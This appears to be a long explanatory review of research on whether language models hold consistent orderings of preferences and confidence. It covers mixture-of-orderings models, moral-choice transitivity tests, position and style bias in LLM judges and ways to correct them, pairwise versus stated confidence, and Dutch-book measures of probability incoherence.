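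Several components in a model's answers to moral dilemmas could reflect several sets of values. The researchers note that models learn from text by millions of authors who disagree, and then from the feedback of many raters. People's answers to these dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured saving children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's answers had a single component, which resembled the largest human one.

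When a model orders cities by population in several ways, the researchers attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities, since disagreement about values can't explain it. Their main example is Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. In DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver third, nearly level with New York, while the component with the most weight ranked it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

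As a simplified example, suppose Denver ranks third in 41% of draws and 41st in the rest, while the other cities keep their places. The tenth-place city then always beats the thirtieth-place city, and each of them beats Denver 59% of the time. Strong transitivity fails, because it requires the tenth-place city to beat Denver at least as often as it beats the thirtieth-place city. The majority choices still form a consistent ordering, with the tenth-place city first, the thirtieth-place city second and Denver last, so counting cycles would not detect the failure.

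In DeepSeek's real answers, 13.8% of the trios that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all trios. (An appendix puts the overall rate at 42%, so it must count violations differently.) A single ordering in which only Denver's score is very noisy could produce a similar pattern. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that their model can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated between items.

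Several components could also reflect ordinary uncertainty rather than rival opinions. Someone unsure of Denver's population might consider many rankings of the cities possible, each with some probability. If a model's answers varied in proportion to such uncertainty, its choice probabilities would form a mixture of orderings even if the probabilities it assigned to the rankings were coherent.

### What the number of components means

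High component counts can be misleading. When the researchers tested their method on simulated answers with known components, it usually recovered them, but it did worse when there were five. The counts for OLMo on populations and DeepSeek on moral dilemmas are close to the limit of five.

A count of one component can also be misleading. OLMo had a single component for half-lives, but its answers departed furthest from strong transitivity among the results reported for that task. The researchers suggest that a model with little knowledge may settle on one uninformative ranking. That could explain the single component, but not the large departures. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B also had one component for half-lives and a clear excess, of 4.1 and 3.1 points. In these cases the answers don't fit one ordering with equal noise, and adding orderings to the mixture model didn't improve the fit.

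The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts answers it wasn't fitted to. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing choice probabilities. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and a version with the coin toss added. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They were small or absent on populations and jokes, even though some of the mixtures fitted there had three or more components, so extra components didn't always improve predictions for new pairs.

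### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues applied stricter tests to the moral choices of five widely used models, using probabilities read from the first token. The choices involved violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six groups of seven violations, arranged by severity. A typical choice in the most severe group was between a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike.

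Each group had 21 pairs, which the models judged in both orders. Each model produced 12 sets of choices, for 60 in all. The researchers checked whether each set fitted one weak ordering (for every pair, the choices agree with it at least half the time), one decisive ordering (at least 90% of the time) or a mixture of orderings.

| Model | Weak ordering | Decisive ordering | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
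| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

In the detailed results, all 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted one weak ordering. Another 23 fitted a weak ordering but no mixture, and 24 fitted neither. The mixture hypothesis therefore explained none of the sets whose majority choices contained a cycle, where it would have been most useful.

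However, a model can fail the mixture test by a very small amount. GPT-5.2 gave the same decisive ordering of the wrongs in the fourth group in both presentation orders, but passed the mixture test in only one of them. When every choice agrees with an ordering at least 90% of the time, the sum in the mixture inequality can exceed its limit of 1 by no more than 0.1. The test uses exact probabilities and has only two results, pass or fail, so a tiny violation counts the same as a large one.

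Presentation order mattered more. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group (87%), reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the trios that violated transitivity. Of the other four, two had the same violation both times, and only two, both from GPT-5.2, produced the same ordering both times.

Some of the changes were small. In GPT-5.2's ranking of the most severe wrongs, only sanctity and authority, which were next to each other, swapped places. Other changes were close to complete reversals. In Grok's fourth group, physical care fell from first place to second-last. A strong position bias could produce such reversals if the original prompts tended to list the same principles first. Some of the 36 weak orderings would then reflect the order in which the prompts listed the principles rather than any judgment of the wrongs.

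### Orderings created by pooling

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of moral judgment do. Four of the five models, all but Llama 4, now fitted both a weak ordering and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study of similar choices. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although it had failed in every separate set.

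An invented example shows how this can happen.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Passes | Fails |
| Another set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Passes | Passes |

The average also satisfies strong transitivity, although neither set does. If two sets both fit the mixture hypothesis, their average does too, because combining two mixtures gives another mixture. But the average can also fit when the separate sets do not, so pooling biases the result in the hypothesis's favour. Averaging can either create or remove weak transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which one set has rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each set fits an ordering, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

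For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ordering matched none of the orderings from the separate groups. The paper says the same of GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's pooled ordering is identical to its fourth group's in both presentation orders.

An exact match is a demanding standard when there are 5,040 possible orderings. DeepSeek's and Grok's pooled orderings each differ from one of that model's separate orderings only by a swap of two neighbours. The pooled orderings may also reflect a real signal. In an earlier survey, people rated the violations of physical care as more serious than those of loyalty in every group, so the models could be responding partly to severity. But a user who asks a single question gets an answer from one set, not from the average, and for a model such as Grok, the pooled ranking predicts that answer poorly.

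### How far do the studies conflict?

*Multiple latent orderings* found that a mixture of orderings usually predicts a model's choices at least as well as a single ordering does, while Wasson and colleagues found that most sets of choices fit no mixture. Both can be true, because a mixture can predict choices as well as a single ordering, or better, and still fit them poorly.

Any mixture of Bradley–Terry models must satisfy the mixture inequality. A single Bradley–Terry model satisfies it because ranking items by noisy scores always puts them in some order. A coin toss also satisfies it, since 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is below 1, and so does any weighted average of rates that satisfy it. Adding components therefore can't make a mixture exactly reproduce rates that break the inequality, but it can bring the predictions closer to those rates, as in this example.

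| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Closest Bradley–Terry model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Closest mixture | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The mixture's total squared error is about a tenth of the Bradley–Terry model's, but its predictions are still wrong for every pair. It would therefore do better in a comparison of predictions but fail a direct test of the inequality, and the study of mixtures reports only the comparison. In the 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' test, no mixture could reproduce the rates exactly, however many components it had, though one might still predict them better than a single ordering.

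Mazeika and colleagues report cycles in under 1% of trios for the largest models, while Wasson and colleagues report that 40% of sets fit no single ordering. These results are also closer than they look, because each set contains 35 trios and one cycle is enough to rule out a single ordering. If 1% of trios were cyclic at random, about 30% of sets would contain at least one cycle. The detailed results from Wasson and colleagues list 39 violations in 2,100 trios, a rate of 1.9%, which is similar to the rates for many LLM judges.

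The studies can't be compared precisely because they differ in other ways too. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the first token, while the study of mixtures sampled complete answers, some of which followed written reasoning. If a model reasons from different values in different runs, sampling could reveal several orderings that a first-token reading would miss. The studies also used different models and different kinds of questions. A choice between two moral wrongs may have no correct answer, unlike a choice between two cities.

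None of these studies directly observed a model using one ordering and then another. The mixture hypothesis implies that several answers from the same draw would be consistent with one another, but each prompt included only one pair. An experimenter could ask for several comparisons in a single reply and see whether the whole ordering changes from one reply to the next.

### Rankings without consistent amounts

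A model can have a stable ordering without being consistent about the distances between items. Suppose it values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at only $5 more than C. The preferences form an ordering, but no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for this kind of inconsistency. Each model read a description of what a person wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel. It then estimated either the most that person would pay for one item, or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Each model answered 300 questions, 15 times each.

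Answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $500 for one flight and $420 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $250. The first flight leaves the traveller $200 better off and the second $170, so the second ticket would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's answer is that the second ticket could cost $20 more, that answer contradicts its estimates and reverses the preference.

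The researchers gave each item the dollar value that best fitted the answers, then tested whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would produce. The errors were larger than chance would produce in all nine groups of questions for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

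Most of the inconsistency between the two kinds of question was in the implied amounts rather than in which offer the model preferred. The amounts differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, while preferences clearly reversed in 2% to 12.5%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83% and 2%. The researchers counted a reversal only when the two estimates clearly favoured opposite offers, so the true rate may be higher.

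The test assumes that an offer's value is what the item is worth to the person minus its price, which may not hold for someone with a tight budget. It also concerns a model's estimates of another person's preferences, not its confidence in claims. But the distinction between order and amount also applies to confidence. A model could consistently rank Monday above Tuesday and Tuesday above Wednesday, yet give contradictory answers about how much more likely one day is than another.

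The type of question may matter for facts too. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein studied whether GPT-4o repeats its mistakes. Mistakes are more informative than correct answers, which could agree just because they are all true. GPT-4o made the same mistakes across different phrasings and languages, which suggests that the mistakes had a stable source. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often led to inconsistent results, and Wolfram and Schein conclude that GPT-4o may have no single model of the world behind all its answers.

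Similarly, Lehmann and colleagues found that models often contradict their own figures when they compare two rivers or cities directly. A model might therefore have a fairly stable ordering for each type of question, but not the same ordering for all of them. Mazeika and colleagues found agreement across paraphrases, languages and labels, but this can't rule out that possibility, because all of those prompts ask the same type of question.

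## Can correcting for order effects recover a reliable ordering?

A model could rank a set of claims consistently and still give answers that depend on which claim comes first. Researchers have tried five main ways to remove that dependence, and each relies on an assumption.

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Average the two orders | Being listed first helps each item in a pair equally |
| Treat a flipped verdict as a tie | The judge flips only when two items are nearly equal |
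| Add a position term to the Bradley–Terry model | Being listed first is worth the same on every pair |
| Score each item separately | The judge uses the scale in the same way each time |
| Train the judge to be consistent | The answers that training rewards are the right ones |

### Averaging and ties

Cai, Fan and colleagues prove in *DIAL* (2026) that if a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model plus a position effect, the higher-scoring item's probability of being chosen, averaged over both orders, is always above one half. Averaging therefore ranks the items correctly, but it pulls the probabilities towards one half. Suppose A scores 1 point more than B, and being listed first is worth 2 points. The judge picks A about 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without the position effect the judge would pick A 73% of the time.

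The averages also stop fitting the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If B in turn scores 1 point more than C, the average for B over C is 61% and the average for A over C is 74%. From the averages for A over B and B over C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts only 71% for A over C. A test based on that model would find a small inconsistency, even though one set of scores produced all the answers. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities, as in *BayesJudge*, avoids this.

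When an experimenter has only verdicts, averaging two opposite verdicts gives a tie. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested whether flips indicate near-ties. Six judges compared 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays that people had graded. The table shows four judges' results on the school texts.

| Judge | Same choice in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | Same choice in both orders, furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
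|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Most judges flipped mainly on close pairs, as the remedy assumes, but Gemma-3-4B flipped on more than half of the pairs that teachers ranked furthest apart, so many of its "ties" were between very different texts. Yet its few consistent verdicts produced a ranking about as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Overall consistency correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points.

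When flips were counted as ties, no judge produced a measurable share of cycles in which every pair had a winner. But in between 4% and 29% of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, yet A beat C. As in the AlpacaEval comparisons, a judge whose underlying preferences are perfectly ordered can produce this pattern. Here it happens when position bias outweighs the small gaps between A and B and between B and C, but not the larger gap between A and C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures such failures by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce an ordering with ties, which is one for this triple.

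### Adding a position term

Instead of cancelling the position effect, researchers can estimate it. For each judge, Cai and colleagues use the equation

ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = *a* − *b* + *oβ*,

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two items, and *o* is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. A positive *β* means that the judge favours the first item, and a negative *β* means that it favours the second. The corrected ranking uses only the scores.

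To estimate *β* reliably, the experimenter needs to vary the order of the items. If some items always come first and are never compared with one another, a position effect looks the same as higher scores for those items. Some designs allow an estimate even when each pair appears in only one order, but they can mistake a real cycle for position bias. Suppose the pairs are A–B, B–C and C–A, and the first item wins 90% of the time in each. The equation fits perfectly if all three scores are equal and *β* is 2.2, so the analysis attributes the whole cycle to position bias. A judge with no position bias and a real cycle would give the same answers. Asking about each pair in both orders distinguishes the two cases, because a real preference would favor the same item in both.

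Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, which compared chatbot responses in both orders. For the hardest test, they took the five judges most sensitive to order, discarded 95% of the swapped comparisons, and added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time. Methods that ignored order predicted human preferences much less accurately under these conditions, while methods with a position term remained stable.

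They also ran simulations in which the position effect varied from pair to pair, although the equation assumes it is constant. They measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the largest variation they tried, τ between the estimated and true rankings fell only from about 0.98 to 0.93. The correction can therefore work even when its assumption is somewhat wrong, at least when a true ranking exists, as it did by design in these simulations.

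Removing position bias doesn't make a judge agree with people, so DIAL also uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared scores. A shared ranking can depend heavily on the prompts behind it. Most prompts in the largest data set were in English. When the researchers used all the available human labels for the other prompts, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall scores in every usable run, but never rejected scores refitted to the non-English prompts. DIAL ranks chatbots across many prompts, so its orderings, like others created by pooling, might not hold for a given prompt.

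### Why style is harder to correct than position

A judge may also favour long or confident answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that if we add a term for this to the equation, comparisons alone can't determine the term's size.

Suppose a judge's choices imply a score of 2 for an elaborate answer and 1 for a terse one. The elaborate answer could be 1 point better. The two could also be equally good, with the judge adding 1 point for elaboration. Or the elaborate answer could be 1 point worse, with the judge adding 2 points for elaboration. All three explanations predict the same choices. Comparing these answers with others doesn't help, because the elaborate answer is elaborate in every comparison. Position is different because an experimenter can put the same answer first in one prompt and second in the next.

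Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real comparisons. The data did not favor any explanation over another, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Standard software still produces a "corrected" ranking, but only because it assumes that style is unrelated to quality. The table shows the results when that assumption is true and when it isn't.

| Items | Is style related to quality? | Share of the best items found, uncorrected | Corrected for style |
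|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about the Moon, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | No, by design | 50% | 82% |
| Summaries from SummEval | Yes | 52% | 43% |
| Answers from Nectar | Yes | 58% | 52% |

The Moon answers each contained six statements, each either true or false. The researchers added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to about half of the answers. Five of the 15 judges were competent but clearly swayed by the phrases. Those five found 61% of the best answers with a majority vote across both orders, the same as with no correction. Removing position bias therefore did not reduce their bias towards elaboration. Several stronger judges found all the best answers without correction, although the researchers tested some on only one to three sets.

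One way to separate quality from style is to write each answer in both a terse and an elaborate version. If the two versions are equally good, the judge's choice between them measures its preference for elaboration. With this design, the researchers could estimate the style term from the comparisons alone.

The other way is to obtain some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking matches them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With five labels, this rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. But the rule was conservative, and even with 40 labels it applied the correction in only 59% of trials where style was unrelated to quality.

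The first design should work particularly well for judgments of likelihood. People can disagree about whether extra phrases make an essay worse, but "The parcel will arrive on Monday" and "Monday is the day on which the parcel will arrive" must be equally likely. If a model consistently judges the longer version more likely, its choice can't reflect likelihood. But rewording can't remove every bias of this kind. A model that tends to choose the more famous of two rivers as the longer one will do so however the question describes them, because the wording doesn't change which river is more famous. Correcting for that bias requires some known river lengths.

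### Scoring each item separately

Scoring each item separately removes the effect of presentation order. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that it also reduced the influence of style. They recorded which of two chatbot replies four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewritten reply won in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases when the replies were scored separately. The direct comparisons already combined both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

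However, separate scores often fail to distinguish items. When the researchers used replies that followed instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. Ties were correct there, but a scale that ties so often may also miss small real differences. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which direct comparison agreed better with people, and other work in which separate scoring was more vulnerable to replies designed to exploit it.

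The two methods can also disagree about the same pair, which *TrustJudge* (2025) calls score-comparison inconsistency. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. When forced to choose, the same judge still picked winners, but its choices were often unstable on questions where the scores were nearly equal. The scores suggest that the judge had almost no preference on these questions and that forcing a choice created one.

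But separate scoring doesn't repair a set of pairwise judgments. It replaces them with answers to another question.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also reward a judge for consistent answers during training. *J1* (2025) describes a reward that the judge receives only if it picks the better response in both orders. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards judgments that stay the same across different ways of evaluating a response.

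Consistency alone doesn't determine which answer is right. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained a judge to make its verdict on a whole set of rules match its verdicts on the individual rules. Inconsistency on new examples fell from 71% to 38%. The paper notes that training the individual verdicts to match the overall one would have been equally valid. Both approaches aim for the same consistency but could lead to different verdicts.

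Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to improve consistency by removing contradictory examples from a judge's training data. Their data came from Qwen2.5-Max, which compared responses from 14 chatbots in both orders. The cleaning had four steps:

1. For each question, draw an arrow between every two responses to show which one won, or a two-way arrow if the verdict flipped.
2. Find every group of three or more responses in which one can follow the arrows from any response to any other and back. Ignore groups in which every pair is tied.
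3. Within each group, rank the responses by their number of wins, with ties for equal numbers.
4. Delete every verdict that disagrees with the new ranking.

This removed about 20% of the data. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the original and cleaned data and tested them on responses from seven other chatbots.

| Measure | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a contradictory group | 64.3% | 50.5% |
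| Agreement with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with people's ranking of chatbots | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Deleting a random 20% of the data made little difference to consistency, so it mattered which verdicts were deleted. Training on the cleaned data made models much more consistent but barely increased their agreement with people. Qwen2.5-Max, which produced the training data, was less consistent than these models but agreed with people slightly more often, at 68.9%.

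The percentages of contradictory responses measure something different from the much lower cycle rates in other studies. If a judge has a perfect ordering of seven responses but flips on every neighbouring pair and no others, the two-way arrows connect all seven in one group, and 100% of them count as contradictory. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fewer flips on close pairs rather than fewer cycles.

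### A stricter test

Any method that scores each item produces a ranking, even if the judge's answers contain no useful information, so getting a ranking doesn't show that the model had an ordering. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B as the judge in the Moon experiment, the method returned a complete corrected ranking, but its top five included only 8% of the five best answers, less than the 17% expected from picking five of the 30 at random.

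A better test would look for the same ordering in separate sets of answers, before any averaging or correction. With 20 uncertain claims, which make 190 pairs, it could work like this:

1. For each pair, choose at random which claim comes first. Make a second list with every order reversed.
2. Ask all the questions on both lists in three wordings, such as "more likely", "higher probability" and "less likely", starting a new conversation each time. This takes 1,140 questions.
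3. Rank the claims separately for each of the six combinations of list and wording, reversing the answers to "less likely".
4. Compare the six rankings using Kendall's τ.
5. Leave out a fifth of the pairs and rank the claims again from one list and wording. Use that ranking to predict the model's answers on the missing pairs in the other list and a different wording.

In step 4, a model with a firm ordering would produce nearly identical rankings, with τ close to 1. Random answers would give a τ near 0. A model that always picked the first claim would produce opposite rankings from the two lists in each wording, with a τ of −1. Averaging the lists would turn all its answers into ties. Repeating one list unchanged would show how much the rankings vary through sampling alone.

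Step 5 guards against rankings that merely summarise the answers used to make them. The predictions should beat simple rules such as "choose the first claim" or "treat the longer claim as likelier". A model that treated longer claims as likelier would choose the longer claim when asked which is more likely and the shorter one when asked which is less likely, so it would pass the first four steps. The set should therefore also include pairs of claims that mean the same thing but differ in length, which should rank about equally.

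The pattern of failures would also be informative. If the rankings agreed on claims that were far apart but not on neighbouring ones, the model would have only a coarse ordering. If they agreed across the two lists but not across wordings, it would have a separate ordering for each wording. If an ordering appeared only after averaging all six sets, it could be a product of the averaging.

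## Do pairwise judgments match the model's stated probabilities and the truth?

A model's confidence ranking can stay the same across question orders and prompt wordings and still have little to do with which answers are right. Researchers test this with questions that have known answers. They can also ask the model which of two questions it is more confident about, then compare its choice with the numerical confidence it gives for each.

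### Turning choices into scores

*Language Models Prefer What They Know*, by Vaishnavi Shrivastava, Ananya Kumar and Percy Liang, reports the main experiment. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, law, common sense and other subjects, using 250 questions from each. Each model answered the questions, then saw them two at a time with its answers and picked the one it was more confident about. They paired each question with up to 15 randomly chosen others. To turn the choices into scores, they treated each choice as a game won by the chosen question, and tried the Bradley–Terry model and two player-rating systems, Elo and TrueSkill.

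The researchers compared the results with two ways of asking the model for its confidence as a number. In the first, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the second, it did this 15 times, and they combined the samples into one answer and one confidence.

The main measure is higher when a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For four questions, it averages the accuracy a user would get by accepting only the model's most confident answer, the top two, the top three and all four.

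| Place of the wrong answer | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | All 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| First | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| All four tied | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last row assumes that the user breaks ties at random. This average also rises when a model gets more questions right, so the researchers also report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows both measures, using the best scoring method for each model.

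| Model | Average accuracy: one rating | 15 ratings | Comparisons | AUROC: one rating | 15 ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 57.5% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 64.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 62.7% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 69.8% | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

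On the main measure, comparisons beat single ratings by an average of 3.5 percentage points and repeated ratings by 1.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model for which repeated ratings beat comparisons, by 0.1 points.

The advantage of comparisons over single ratings is convincing because it appears in every model on both measures. Their advantage over repeated ratings is much less convincing. More than half of it comes from Llama, and without Llama the average gain is 0.9 points. On AUROC, repeated ratings beat comparisons for three of the five models. Choosing the best scoring method after seeing the results also slightly favours comparisons. With Elo, for example, Gemini's comparisons scored 80.9%, just below its repeated ratings.

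The results varied by subject too. On college chemistry, Llama's comparisons scored 75.1% and its single ratings 58.5%. On a test of common sense, its repeated ratings scored 92.0% and its comparisons at most 87.0%.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried two changes with GPT-4o. Asking it to explain each choice lowered the score slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%. The model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. Hiding its answers and asking which question was more difficult lowered the score to 81.9%. GPT-4o could therefore judge difficulty fairly well from the questions alone, but most likely also used its answers when it could see them. The second change also altered what the model was asked to judge, so hiding the answers may not account for the whole drop.

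### What the scores leave out

The paper mentions "occasional circular preferences" but doesn't count them, and they aren't visible in the scores. The data were enough to estimate how common they were, because with 15 random partners for each of 250 questions, a task should contain about 4,000 groups of three questions in which the model compared every pair.

The scores also don't measure how often the model is right. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled each set of scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, so even a model that got every question wrong would have a question with a score of 1. An experimenter needs some questions with known answers to turn such scores into probabilities.

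This limits a later use of the method in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025). The study tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and measured their confidence with both ratings and comparisons. It reports that weaker models overestimate their ability, and that models are more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. Stronger models looked underconfident in the comparisons.

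The researchers measured overconfidence by rescaling a model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting its accuracy from the average score. If the scores are spread evenly over that range, the average will be about 0.5. A model with 90% accuracy will then look underconfident by 40 points, and one with 30% accuracy will look overconfident by 20 points, regardless of the probabilities either would state. The comparisons can show which languages a model is more confident about, but not whether it is overconfident. The study's ratings don't have this problem.

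### Why single ratings do worse

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible ratings.

If a model gives the same rating to a share *s* of its answers, about *s*² of all pairs tie at that rating. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each model's most common rating.

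| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers | Different ratings used | AUROC | Pairs tied at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 21 | 88% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 28 | 84% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 19 | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 24 | 80% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 17 | 79% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 15 | 74% | 31% |

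Almost half of all pairs are tied on Gemini's ratings, whereas a forced comparison always ranks one answer above the other. The ratings each model gave most often were also too high. Gemini was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it rated 95.

All six models, and a seventh that Dai and Wang added for this test, distinguished right from wrong answers better when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst results. When the researchers changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the models still gave ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect a tendency to write certain numbers.

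Even so, coarse ratings can rank answers well. The AUROC figures in the table are similar to those for comparisons in the older models, though the questions were different. Comparisons may therefore help less in newer models. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) also found that ratings ranked answers well but had few levels, across 25 combinations of model and data set. On one set of yes/no questions, six models' ratings gave a user between one and eight cut-offs for accepting an answer. With only one cut-off, the user can't choose to accept just the most reliable answers.

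Another way to get finer scores is to sample many answers and count how often they agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), this method had roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence and gave the most accurate probabilities, but used about ten times as much compute. Stated confidence, agreement between samples and confidence read from internal activity did not behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. Fifteen comparisons per question use a similar amount of compute to repeated sampling, so it is fairer to compare them with that than with a single rating.

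### Probabilities that don't fit together

A model's stated probabilities can also contradict one another. An early test came from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

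P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first sum was usually close to zero, but the second was too high. Sums with two more plus signs than minus signs were higher still. People's answers show the same pattern. The larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a model in which each estimate moves towards one half. Suppose the underlying probability is θ and the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. In the first sum, the 0.1s cancel because there are two plus signs and two minus signs. In the second, one is left over, so the total is 0.1 instead of zero.

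With this kind of error, a higher θ still always produces a higher answer, so the answers rank every claim exactly as the underlying probabilities do. A model could therefore state incoherent probabilities while its comparisons satisfy all the rules of comparative probability.

### Measuring incoherence by a guaranteed loss

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure how serious a model's incoherence is by how much a bettor could win from the model for certain. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes one side lose whatever happens.

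Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "the parcel arrives on Monday" and 0.5 to "the parcel doesn't arrive on Monday". We treat these numbers as fair prices, in dollars, for tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true. Someone who bought both tickets at these prices would pay $1.10 and get back $1, losing 10 cents whether or not the parcel arrives on Monday.

To compare sets of different sizes, Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to $1. Here the bettor can sell half of each ticket, for 55 cents in total, and pay out 50 cents. The guaranteed profit is 5 cents, or 0.05. In general, it is

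max<sub>*b*</sub> min<sub>outcomes</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*), with Σ|*b<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ 1,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the stated probability of a claim, *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the claim.

The same number is also the smallest ε for which changing each stated probability by at most ε can make the set coherent. In the example, 0.55 and 0.45 are coherent, and each differs from the model's stated probability by 0.05.

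If two stated probabilities differ by more than 2ε, the nearby coherent set must rank those claims in the same order, because each coherent probability is within ε of the stated one. If they differ by less, the order might reverse.

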